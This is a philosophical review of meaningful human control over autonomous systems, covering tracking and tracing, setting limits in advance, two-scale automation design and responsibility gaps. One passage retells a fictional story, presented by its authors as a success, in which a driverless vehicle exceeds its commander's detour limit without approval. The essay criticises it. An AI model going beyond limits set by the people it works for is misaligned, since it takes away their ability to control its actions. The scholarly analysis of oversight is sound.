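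1. People define where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can, and the system stays within those limits. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. For the hiring system, the limits might reflect the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.
2. The people and the software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver expects the car to steer while the car's software has left the steering to her, nobody steers. In hiring, everyone involved needs to mean the same thing by "competence".
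3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves her with authority she cannot use.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions. People who make morally important decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible, and an investigator can later find the decisions that led to a particular outcome.

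Asking a dispatcher to confirm a ranking in three seconds violates the ability and authority property. To fix this, her employer could give her more time and information, or hold somebody else responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies tracking and tracing to AI agents that write software, notes that organisations often hold the nearest person responsible for a failure even if she had no power to prevent it. It recommends moving responsibility to whoever already has the controls.

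Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but do not claim they guarantee meaningful control. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A system that ranks emergency calls presumably needs more of each than one that ranks complaints about late buses.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of the properties into survey questions. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a partially automated car that, in every automated trial, steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. After each trial, the drivers rated their agreement with statements, for example that they had sufficient control or that the car understood their intentions. The more a driver and the car pulled the steering wheel against each other, the less the driver felt understood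 by the car. But slower reactions to the failure were associated with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The participants were young people from one university, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Even so, the reaction-time finding is a reason not to rely on operators' own impressions when judging whether they have control.

### Reasons beyond the operator's

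A system can respond well to the reasons behind each action and still fail to respond to the larger reasons people have for using it. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the reasons behind each action proximal and the larger ones distal. A driver's proximal reason might be to slow down for a bend, and her distal reason to get home safely.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash in her diary. But students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away far more students than journalists or collaborators. The research leader is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, although she might have approved each refusal. Similarly, an ambulance service could justify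 how it ranks each call and still leave the same rural district waiting longest every night.

Distal reasons often belong to people other than the operator, such as managers, regulators and the public. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes these people into account in nine principles drawn from work on defence, automated driving, healthcare and related ideas about control. Two of the principles are tracking and tracing themselves. The others call on organisations to:

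- distinguish distal from proximal control
- consider the whole system, including the institutions around it
- apply meaningful human control both when designing a system and when evaluating it
- keep improving both the technology and the people who use it
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how people and machines share control
- provide backups in case something fails.

Calvert points out that backups were not previously part of the theory. He also admits that his framework captures tracking less well than tracing. An organisation can draw a diagram of who controls what, but somebody still has to define the human reasons each system should respond to and check that it does. An organisation could still have software that favours landlines even if it followed the principles carefully and knew exactly who was responsible.

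### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from the ethics and law of war and identify three roles for the human.

As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunction from causing unlawful harm. Machines may outperform people on average and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests, image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

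The human's role as an "accountability attractor" is to be someone a court could fairly hold responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon behaves in a way its commander could not have foreseen, and each engineer had only a small part in building it, there may be nobody who had either. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state would not make up for this, because criminal law also condemns the act as wrong.

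The human acts as a "moral agency enactor" by ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Amoroso and Tamburrini base this role on human dignity, so a more accurate machine would not remove the need for it.

They require human control to fulfil all three roles in every case, but how much human involvement this takes can vary. They propose if-then rules based on what a weapon does, where it operates and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting, a human must supervise it and be able to override it. A human must choose the targets unless states have agreed on an exception of this kind. An ambulance service could write similar rules. Software might rank the calls about minor injuries by itself, but a dispatcher would have to choose when two people in mortal danger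 needed the same ambulance.

The moral agency role is the hardest to transfer to civilian life. The medical director at the first service decided how the software should rank patients but made no decision about any particular patient. Someone who thinks dignity requires a human decision in each case would object, even though the service meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. Others might reply that hospitals have long used general rules to decide who is treated first, and that patients don't usually feel insulted by them.

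### What the phrase means

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) acknowledges that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition. It cites the philosopher Scott Robbins, who finds several meanings in each word of the phrase. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the humans qualified to exercise it, or the things in life that humans ought to decide for themselves. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a government or a person affected by the system. People may want "control" over the data used to train a system, over its outputs, or over whether anyone should use it at all.

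Some of these meanings conflict in practice. Letting dispatchers change the ranking gives them more control over who gets an ambulance and the medical director less. The callers have no control in either case. It makes little sense to ask whether the service is under meaningful human control without saying who should control what.

Robbins wants to draw attention to questions that designers overlook, and he does not recommend giving up the phrase "meaningful human control". A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept most of his analysis, because their conditions deliberately leave open which people and which reasons are relevant. But a supplier could exploit this openness by choosing whichever meaning its product satisfies. A claim of meaningful control is informative only if it names the people in control, what they control and which reasons the system responds to.

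### Whose reasons count?

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous too. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of acting. Suppose a mistaken study leads a medical director to believe that patients with a certain kind of chest pain can safely wait. Her belief motivates her to put them low on the list, but the danger they are in is a normative reason to put them near the top. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. Guidance control was meant to separate people who can act on good reasons from those who can't, such as addicts. An addict acts on her motives, so she must lack the ability to respond to normative reasons.

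This is a problem if tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible. On many consequentialist theories, the fact that an ambulance would save a life is a reason for anyone to send it, the software engineer as much as the medical director. So we could know that the software tracks this reason and still not know which of them is responsible for what it does.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons because of their roles. A medical director has duties to callers that a passer-by does not, even if everyone has some reason to want the callers to survive. They accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has a suitable role. The reply distinguishes the director from a passer-by but is less helpful for distinguishing her from the engineer, whose role also brings duties to the callers.

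Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution, which uses tracking only to determine whether a system responds to the right reasons, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. This fits the case of the second ambulance service, where the medical director was clearly responsible even though the software failed to track her reasons.

Neither solution settles which reasons are right when people disagree. Some people might want an ambulance service to favour a child over an elderly person in equal danger, while others would consider this unjust. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the values it should serve.

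### Control and autonomy

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define meaningful human control by the conditions that responsibility requires. If a system meets those conditions, someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does, but that doesn't mean anyone is better able to govern their own life.

Suppose a fourth ambulance service deliberately ranks calls from a poor district lower because people there rarely complain. The software does exactly what the managers want, and they know that they are responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also warn that meaningful control does not stop people from designing or using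 a system unethically. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the fourth service would fail the tracking condition, because the managers' reasons do not justify what they do. But on the original account, the managers have meaningful control and use it in a way that leaves people in the poor district worse off.

The first service passes on either reading, and its callers benefit. People who survive an emergency can go on with their lives, which is the most basic kind of gain in autonomy. However, this gain comes from the good ranking, so callers to the third service receive it too as long as the phone lines are clear. Meaningful control makes the gain more secure because someone can notice a problem and correct it. But it gives callers no say in how the service ranks them, and dispatchers who used to judge the calls themselves may now have less use for their skills. Showing that the system had made any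 of these people more autonomous would require looking at what each of them can now choose and do.

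## Can people control a system that they do not supervise as it acts?

People would gain very little by delegating to a machine if they could control it only by watching it. Sally, for example, could not read her novel while her robot made the tea. The claim that more autonomous machines can give people more autonomy, provided people keep meaningful control, is therefore strongest if a machine can carry out a person's will while acting alone. Wood argues that this is possible even when nobody can stop or redirect the machine once it has started. His argument is about weapons, where losing control could be disastrous, and he expects it to apply to other fields with some changes.

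### Control set in advance

The argument has five steps:

1. Machines execute processes that people have set up. They have no will of their own that could compete with a person's.
2. People never fully control the outcomes of what they do. They control their actions and the processes they set in motion. Wind can blow a bullet off course, but the person who fired it still had control of the gun.
3. Before a machine starts, people can limit where and when it operates, what equipment it carries and what it may target. Each limit rules out some of the things it could otherwise do.
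4. If people understand the machine well enough to foresee what it is likely to do within those limits, and choose the limits to suit its weaknesses, then what it does follows from their choices.
5. They therefore have meaningful control of the machine, even if they cannot intervene later.

Some limits are physical. A weapon carrying a single grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Others are part of the program, such as an instruction to shut down after an hour or never to fire at anything with certain markings.

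Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can reliably tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland. She might also launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. Normally she might require all the sensors to identify a tank before the weapon fires, but on soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she might turn the vibration sensor off.

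Suppose she sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and it hits a bulldozer despite her precautions. Wood says that she still had control, because she knew this could happen and launched the weapon anyway. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may also be inside.

Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. A weapon is usually called "off the loop" if nobody takes part in the firing loop. Wood thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop, where the commander did all her work before the launch.

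Wood adds that soldiers already use mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch. If control had to be direct, all of these would be out of control. The comparison is a good argument against requiring control at the moment of action. But an artillery shell goes where the gunner aimed it, whereas the anti-tank weapon selects targets from whatever it finds, so much more depends on the fourth step and on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will find. Wood accepts that people must take more precautions as the distance in time and space grows.

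### Losing control and misusing it

Wood also uses his smart thermostat example to argue against the tracking condition. Suppose the owner can change the settings only early in the morning and forgets about her colleague's visit, so the room is too cold for the colleague. The thermostat does not respond to her moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says that she still has meaningful control over it but uses that control badly.

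Wood makes the same reply about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, partly because a weapon cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood answers that the law does not require weapons to reason.

This disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the machine together with the people and procedures around it. The anti-tank weapon cannot recognise a farmer, but if a commander keeps it away from farmland, the whole arrangement responds to the farmer's safety. The forgetful owner did nothing similar for her colleague, so on their account her arrangement fails the tracking condition.

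Both accounts allow us to blame the owner. Wood's account has the advantage that the owner cannot excuse herself by saying that she had no control. However, it means that telling the colleague that the thermostat is under meaningful human control gives the colleague little information about the risk of falling ill.

### Extending and offloading the will

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to use it responsibly and reliably for her own purpose, so that its actions carry out her intention. A "will-offloading" machine leads people to defer to it, so that its outputs replace their own judgement.

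His test requires the person to make the decision herself, before the machine acts on it, and to know the machine well enough to foresee the likely results and narrow them by setting limits. The commander with the anti-tank weapon passes if she has thought about the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses before launching it.

Wood's example of will-offloading is a decision-support system that analyses military intelligence and recommends targets. A human approves every strike, so she is in the loop. But she sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and it influences everything she considers afterwards. She may also trust the system more than she trusts herself. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. If she defers to the system, Wood says, she is not meaningfully controlling anything. A person could therefore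 have more control over a weapon that nobody supervises than over one that requires her approval for each strike.

Wood argues that autonomous weapons differ in kind from decision support, even if a senior officer can also extend their will through decision support by setting the system's parameters to get certain results and telling analysts to act on its recommendations. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement first, because they know they will soon be unable to control it, whereas the analyst gets involved only after the machine has made its recommendation.

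This describes the typical cases, but there are others. An analyst could write down her own assessment before looking at the recommendation. A commander could accept the manufacturer's default settings, or let planning software choose the place and time of the attack. It seems more accurate to say that the same machine can be will-extending or will-offloading, depending on how people use it. Wood partly agrees, since he says that design and training affect how much users defer, and he calls his account of the distinction only a brief first look. Anyone applying the test would need to know what the user did, such as whether she ever changed the default limits.

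### When the assumptions fail

Wood assumes that the people who deploy a system act in good faith and know its limits, and that the system does not learn during use.

He defends the first by saying that no rules would matter to people acting in bad faith. This is too strong, because people who don't care about a rule may still follow it if somebody checks and penalizes violations. A deployer acting in bad faith may also still have control. A commander who deliberately sends the anti-tank weapon to destroy farm machinery is extending her will very effectively, but her control doesn't make the use acceptable. Good faith may not be enough either, since an honest deployer who benefits from wide limits may persuade herself that they are safe. Other people therefore have a reason to check the limits.

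A deployer who doesn't know the system's limits fails Wood's own test. A commander who has never heard about the problem with bulldozers has no reason to avoid building sites. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes a case of hidden automation in the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automated system that relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022). Although the pilots were on board, they could not plan for the weaknesses of a system they didn't know about.

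Wood says that people control even unpredictable systems, and compares them to grenades, whose fragments scatter in ways nobody can predict exactly. But a soldier knows roughly how far the fragments will fly, while nobody knows how far the effects of an unknown software fault will reach. Physical limits are valuable because they don't depend on the software. An instruction to attack only tanks fails if the software mistakes tractors for tanks, but a weapon with a range of five miles still can't go beyond five miles.

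The third assumption excludes machines that keep learning after deployment. Testing shows how a machine behaved at the time of the test, and a machine that has since changed may behave differently within the same limits. Wood's thermostat is a borderline case because it includes a learning program. If the program keeps learning in the owner's office, she may no longer be able to foresee what the thermostat will do. She could still protect her visitor by setting a minimum temperature that the program cannot change.

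### Two scales instead of one

For decades, engineers have described automation with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale treats control as zero-sum, because a designer using it can give the machine more control only by giving the person less.

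Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposes two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should often aim for a high level of both. He gives four possible designs for a device that supplies pain relief to a hospital patient:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a suitable dose from sensors and medical data, and staff monitor the devices |
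| **Low human control** | A drip supplies a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

Better software might not fix a weakness of the machine that chooses every dose, because its sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. The design with high levels of both human control and automation lets her report her pain by squeezing the trigger, while the software protects her from an overdose and explains why there is a limit. She has more say over her own body than she would with the drip, and more automation helps make this safe.

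Shneiderman and Wood use "control" differently. Shneiderman classifies airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons as high in automation and low in human control, because nobody has time to intervene while they act. On Wood's account, people could have meaningful control of the same devices by setting limits beforehand. Liu and Xu treat the combination of high autonomy and low control as a problem in general, but Shneiderman accepts it for tasks that require rapid action, provided that designers test the devices extensively and monitor them in use. In practice, he and Wood both rely mainly on what people do before the device acts.

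Shneiderman supports his framework with examples rather than experiments. A phone camera adjusts focus and exposure automatically while its user decides what to photograph, and a lift runs itself while passengers choose the floor. These examples refute the view that more automation always means less human control. They don't show how often designers can achieve high levels of both, because he chose them as successes and acknowledges that many real designs are flawed. He also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, nobody can check whether a new product scores highly on both scales.

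Pacailler, Yahoodik and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Beyond a Two-Dimensional Framework*, want to add to the framework rather than replace it. They point out that because people have limited attention, monitoring a machine can distract them from their main task, and that reliable automation can make them complacent. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines flight crashed at San Francisco after the pilot failed to notice that the automatic throttle was not controlling the aircraft's speed. Ordinary users may understand even less than pilots. In one survey the paper cites, 83% of drivers could not predict what adaptive cruise control would do in a particular situation.

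They add that more human control is sometimes worse. Older antivirus programs asked users what to do about every virus, and people who knew little about security could easily choose wrongly. Newer programs isolate infected files automatically. Shneiderman also warns against excessive human control, and cites aircraft that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground.

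People struggle to stay alert for hours, which gives them a reason to set a system's limits calmly in advance. Both supervising a system and setting its limits in advance require people to understand it. The University of York advises that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Setting limits in advance gives them more time, but a driver who cannot predict what her cruise control will do cannot choose good limits for it either.

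### Control over each attack

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for more than control set in advance. Human Rights Watch, in a 2016 document that Wood quotes, wanted humans to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Taken literally, this rules out any weapon that selects its own targets after launch. Wood calls this requirement a ban in disguise, though he acknowledges that these groups also openly call for one. He objects that it would prohibit missile-defense systems, which often have no human in or on the loop. It might even prohibit some ordinary weapons that release several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack.

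The answer depends largely on what counts as one attack. Wood notes that in international law the term can cover a larger concerted effort. If a commander sends a weapon to one square of the map for an hour to destroy a column of tanks, one could call the whole mission a single attack and say that she controls it. Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper with Moyes, has since taken a position quite close to Wood's. She says that meaningful human control was always about "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans", not direct physical control.

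They could still disagree about surprises. Devitt (2023) reports in *Meaningful human command* that the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Suppose a farmer unexpectedly drives a tractor through the target area at night. A supervisor might see the tractor and call off the attack, but nobody can do that if the weapon is off the loop. Wood's argument identifies who should answer for the farmer's death, but nobody would be in a position to prevent it at the last moment. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say that the human can no longer act as a fail-safe.

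This is a strong reason for supervision where supervision works, but a weaker one if the supervisor would have only three seconds to react or the enemy is jamming her radio link. Requiring a human on the loop in those conditions could provide somebody to blame without making the farmer any safer.

### Only persons can answer

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, raises an objection that applies even if the weapon never makes a mistake. She draws on the philosophers Stephen Darwall, Robert Brandom and Peter Strawson, who understand responsibility as part of the relationships between people. When we hold someone responsible, we demand an explanation from them as an equal. They must be able to recognise the demand, give their reasons and perhaps show remorse. A machine cannot do any of this, however advanced it is. Battaglia concludes that ultimate authority over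 life and death must remain with human beings.

Wood could accept most of this argument, since he also denies that machines are agents and wants the person who launches a weapon to answer for what it does. Battaglia gives good reasons not to hold machines responsible and not to expect a program to replace moral judgement. But these reasons leave open whether people keep ultimate authority when they exercise it only by setting rules in advance.

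Suppose the anti-tank weapon kills a soldier, and his sister asks the commander why he died. The commander can explain why she ordered an attack on the armoured vehicles in that area, but she can't give a reason for targeting him in particular, because she didn't know he was there. Someone who shares Battaglia's view might say that nobody treated him as a person whose death required a decision. Wood would say that the commander made the decision and has explained her reasons for it.

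An artillery officer may also kill people she has never seen, which is a problem for the objection. If the sister is entitled to reasons that concern her brother in particular, much of ordinary warfare fails to provide them. To avoid this conclusion, Battaglia would need to explain why it matters that a machine, rather than a human, matched the brother to the commander's description of a target.

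### Command instead of control

Some writers on military technology would prefer to speak of human command. Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" because people cannot follow many machines at once, or machines that act much faster than people can think. People also lose concentration when a machine does almost nothing for days. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander specifies what a machine may do while nobody can intervene. The commander would prepare by working through simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace.

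Devitt's model for this kind of control is the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide. Devitt admits that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. But Devitt points out that people can restrict a machine to tasks they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind. The battlefield may still change, however, just as an illness does. Devitt also insists that commanders have all the relevant facts, and would not hold a commander responsible if somebody had given her only some of them to suit their own agenda.

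In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) understand control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and think that insisting on it defeats the purpose of autonomous machines. They base their alternative on "mission command", in which an officer explains what she wants and why, and her subordinates work out how to do it. The machine would act freely within the bounds of the commander's intent.

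Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story of a driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and instructs the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander finds out partway through and approves. They present this as a success, comparable to good initiative from a human subordinate.

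The story is a poor example of control in Wood's sense, because the vehicle exceeded a limit the commander had set. She approved the detour only after it had begun, and she might have refused. She could have kept control by giving an additional instruction in advance, such as permission to take a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle lost contact. Battaglia's point also weakens the comparison with a human subordinate. A soldier who exceeded orders could explain the decision and accept blame if it was wrong. The vehicle can supply a record of its route, but only people can answer for the detour. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, is impossible with a machine. They are more optimistic that machines can follow a commander's intent, but a fictional story is weak evidence that real machines can do so.

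In the story, the commander rejects the fastest route to surgery partly because it could expose the rest of the unit to enemy fire. This may be the right choice, but the wounded soldier in the vehicle has no say in this or any other limit. An advance control directive can therefore extend the commander's will without extending the soldier's. An advance care directive is different because the patient who writes it is also the person it applies to, so it lets her govern her own life when she can no longer speak. Devitt notes that commanders also take a risk, since they may face blame or lasting distress if a machine causes harm. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not give the people affected a share in the decision.

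## Does more automation demand a higher standard of responsibility?

A commander who cannot recall a weapon has to take all her precautions before she launches it. The higher-standard argument extends this thought to automation in general: the more an organisation automates, the stricter the standard of responsibility that the makers and users of its systems ought to meet. There are at least four separate reasons for believing this:

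- Care taken beforehand has to make up for supervision that is missing later.
- A system can repeat one error in thousands of cases.
- The people affected find a system's errors harder to detect and contest.
- Whoever gains from delegating a task should bear the risks of doing so.

These reasons rest on different premises, so one can accept some and reject others. They also support different standards, such as a duty to test a system thoroughly or a duty to pay for any harm it does.

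### Making up for less supervision

A person supervising a machine can catch some of its errors before they hurt anyone. If the deployer removes that supervision, more errors reach the people the machine affects, who usually had no say in the change. The deployer therefore owes them some other protection, such as longer testing or tighter limits on where the machine operates.

An expert group that advised the European Commission accepted this reasoning in its non-binding 2019 guidelines. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which summarises them, calls for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over a system, other things being equal. But the risks often differ. The Commission points out that recommending an unsuitable book is far less dangerous than misdiagnosing a cancer, so a book recommender that nobody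 watches may need less testing than a diagnostic program that a doctor checks.

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann apply the same idea to developers. Every engineer has a duty to think ahead about the harm a product might do. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that developers of autonomous systems must think even more carefully, because they hand decisions to a machine and often cannot predict what it will decide.

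Robin Murphy and David Woods reach a related conclusion by rewriting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which makes the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods's first law applies to people instead. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) reports that it forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". This law places the duty on the deployer before the robot starts work, but its standard does not rise with automation, because it is already the highest for every robot.

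How much extra care a deployer owes when removing a human supervisor depends on how many errors the supervisor was catching. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions. If a supervisor catches 15 of them, five get through, and a deployer who removes her must improve the system until it makes only five. If she catches two, 18 get through, and removing her makes little difference, though 18 may already have been too many. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that human operators will detect every anomaly. A deployer who believes this will test a supervised system too little. Someone therefore has to measure how many errors supervisors catch, and the standard should depend on the result.

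Careful design and testing also cannot fully replace supervision. Testers find the kinds of error they think to look for, while a supervisor may notice something nobody expected. Designers can reduce this disadvantage by planning for failures they can't predict in detail. For example, they may not know when a robot will lose its radio signal, but they know it sometimes will, and they can program the robot to stop when that happens.

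### The same error in thousands of cases

Suppose police officers check 100 cases a day and get 5% of them wrong. Their force then buys a system that checks 10,000 cases a day and gets 1% wrong. These numbers are invented too:

| Who checks the cases | Cases a day | Error rate | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, before automation | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The system | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Officers, if they had checked as many cases as the system | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

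The system's error rate is a fifth of the officers', but it makes twenty times as many errors as they used to because it handles a hundred times as many cases. Whether this counts against the system depends on how many cases officers would have checked without it. If they would have kept checking 100 a day, the system adds 95 errors a day. If they would have checked all 10,000, it prevents 400. The break-even point is 2,000 cases, where officers would also have made 100 errors.

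Organisations are tempted to carry out more checks when each one costs less, so automation will often add decisions as well as replace them. The additional checks may help some people, such as the owner of a stolen car, but the errors will affect others whom the police would previously have left alone. To check 10,000 cases a day with no more than five errors, a police force would need a system that was wrong in at most one case in 2,000.

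An automated system's errors may follow a different pattern from human errors. This matters even if the system merely replaces human decisions and fewer people suffer errors than before, when the argument from scale seems to fail. Officers make mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness or bad handwriting, and these tend to affect different people. A program that misreads one style of number plate, however, may flag the same driver every morning. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives several examples of biased systems, including one that estimated students' grades and favoured pupils at private schools. A single flaw of that kind can disadvantage a whole group.

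A shared cause also makes errors easier to fix. Halving the system's error rate prevents 50 errors a day, whereas halving the officers' original rate would have prevented two or three. A week of testing therefore prevents far more errors than the same effort would have before automation, so a deployer has less excuse for skipping it. This is a reason for a higher standard whether the system adds decisions or replaces them.

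### Errors that are hard to contest

Goetze discusses a student who applies for a loan. She has no credit history, but the bank has a special offer for students. If a financial adviser forgets to mention it, she can say that she is a student and prove it. If a computer decides and the form has no field for student status, she has no way to supply that information. She can also ask the adviser for reasons, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator if they are bad. With the computer, she may not learn how the decision was reached or who could change it.

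These problems do not depend on how often the system is wrong. An applicant affected by the only error in 10,000 decisions is no better able to find out what happened than if there had been a thousand errors. Even with a more accurate system, somebody still needs to explain decisions and correct them.

Chiodo (2021) describes a small case of this kind in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*. Google was displaying the wrong university next to her name. Each time she submitted an online correction form with links to official websites, she received the same automatic refusal. She eventually found that a former publisher's website still listed a position she had left more than a dozen years earlier. She spoke to a person at the publisher, who corrected the page, and Google's information then changed too.

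People can have the same experience with offices that use no software. A program can also keep an exact record of the information it used, which an official may not remember. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's expert group, calls for such records and lists accessible redress among its requirements. A well-designed system could be easier to challenge than a human official. The argument therefore supports a duty to design systems this way, and it applies most strongly to deployers who don't.

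### Who gains and who bears the risk

A bank that replaces its loan advisers with software saves their salaries, while applicants bear the risk that the software will misjudge them. It seems fair for the bank to compensate applicants for their losses when this happens. Technology and Society approvingly quotes Mamdani and Pitt, who hold that the owner of a software agent assumes responsibility for everything it might do on her behalf, whether or not she approved each action. They base this on the owner's relationship to the agent rather than on who benefits, though the owner usually does benefit.

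Goetze reports that Helen Nissenbaum made a more demanding proposal in the 1990s. She wanted software developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm their products cause even if they did nothing wrong. Manufacturers of hazardous materials can already be liable in this way.

The principle that whoever gains should bear the risk applies to anyone who endangers others for her own benefit, with or without a machine. Automating a task increases a person's responsibility under this principle only if it increases her gain or the risk to others. Sally, whose robot brings her tea, has very little responsibility under it, because she gets the tea and is also the person most likely to be scalded.

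### Responsibility gaps

A higher standard of responsibility achieves little if nobody can fairly be held to it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this may happen with machines that learn.

Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified; otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. If a person burns down her house with an ordinary candle, she is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles are not supposed to explode. The operator learns what to expect from the operating manual, which transfers both control and responsibility to her.

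A machine that learns can behave in ways the manual doesn't describe, even if it has no defect. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to its users' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have eliminated such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machines do.

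Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of several gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly be blamed for a wrong | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain her reasons to another person | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis |
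| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

Each of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm that is hard to blame on any one person. Artificial intelligence makes this worse by involving more people and making the process harder to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly avoid blame, they will try less hard to prevent harm, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

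Responsibility can be hard to assign even when many people are responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design had several faults. Plenty of people were to blame, but investigators had trouble working out how much blame each deserved. Many supposed gaps in responsibility for automated systems may also be cases where blame is hard to divide, not cases where nobody is to blame.

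### Responsibility through delegation

Matthias leaves room for an answer to his argument when he allows, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. People chose to sell and install a lift that could strand the executive, even though nobody chose that outcome.

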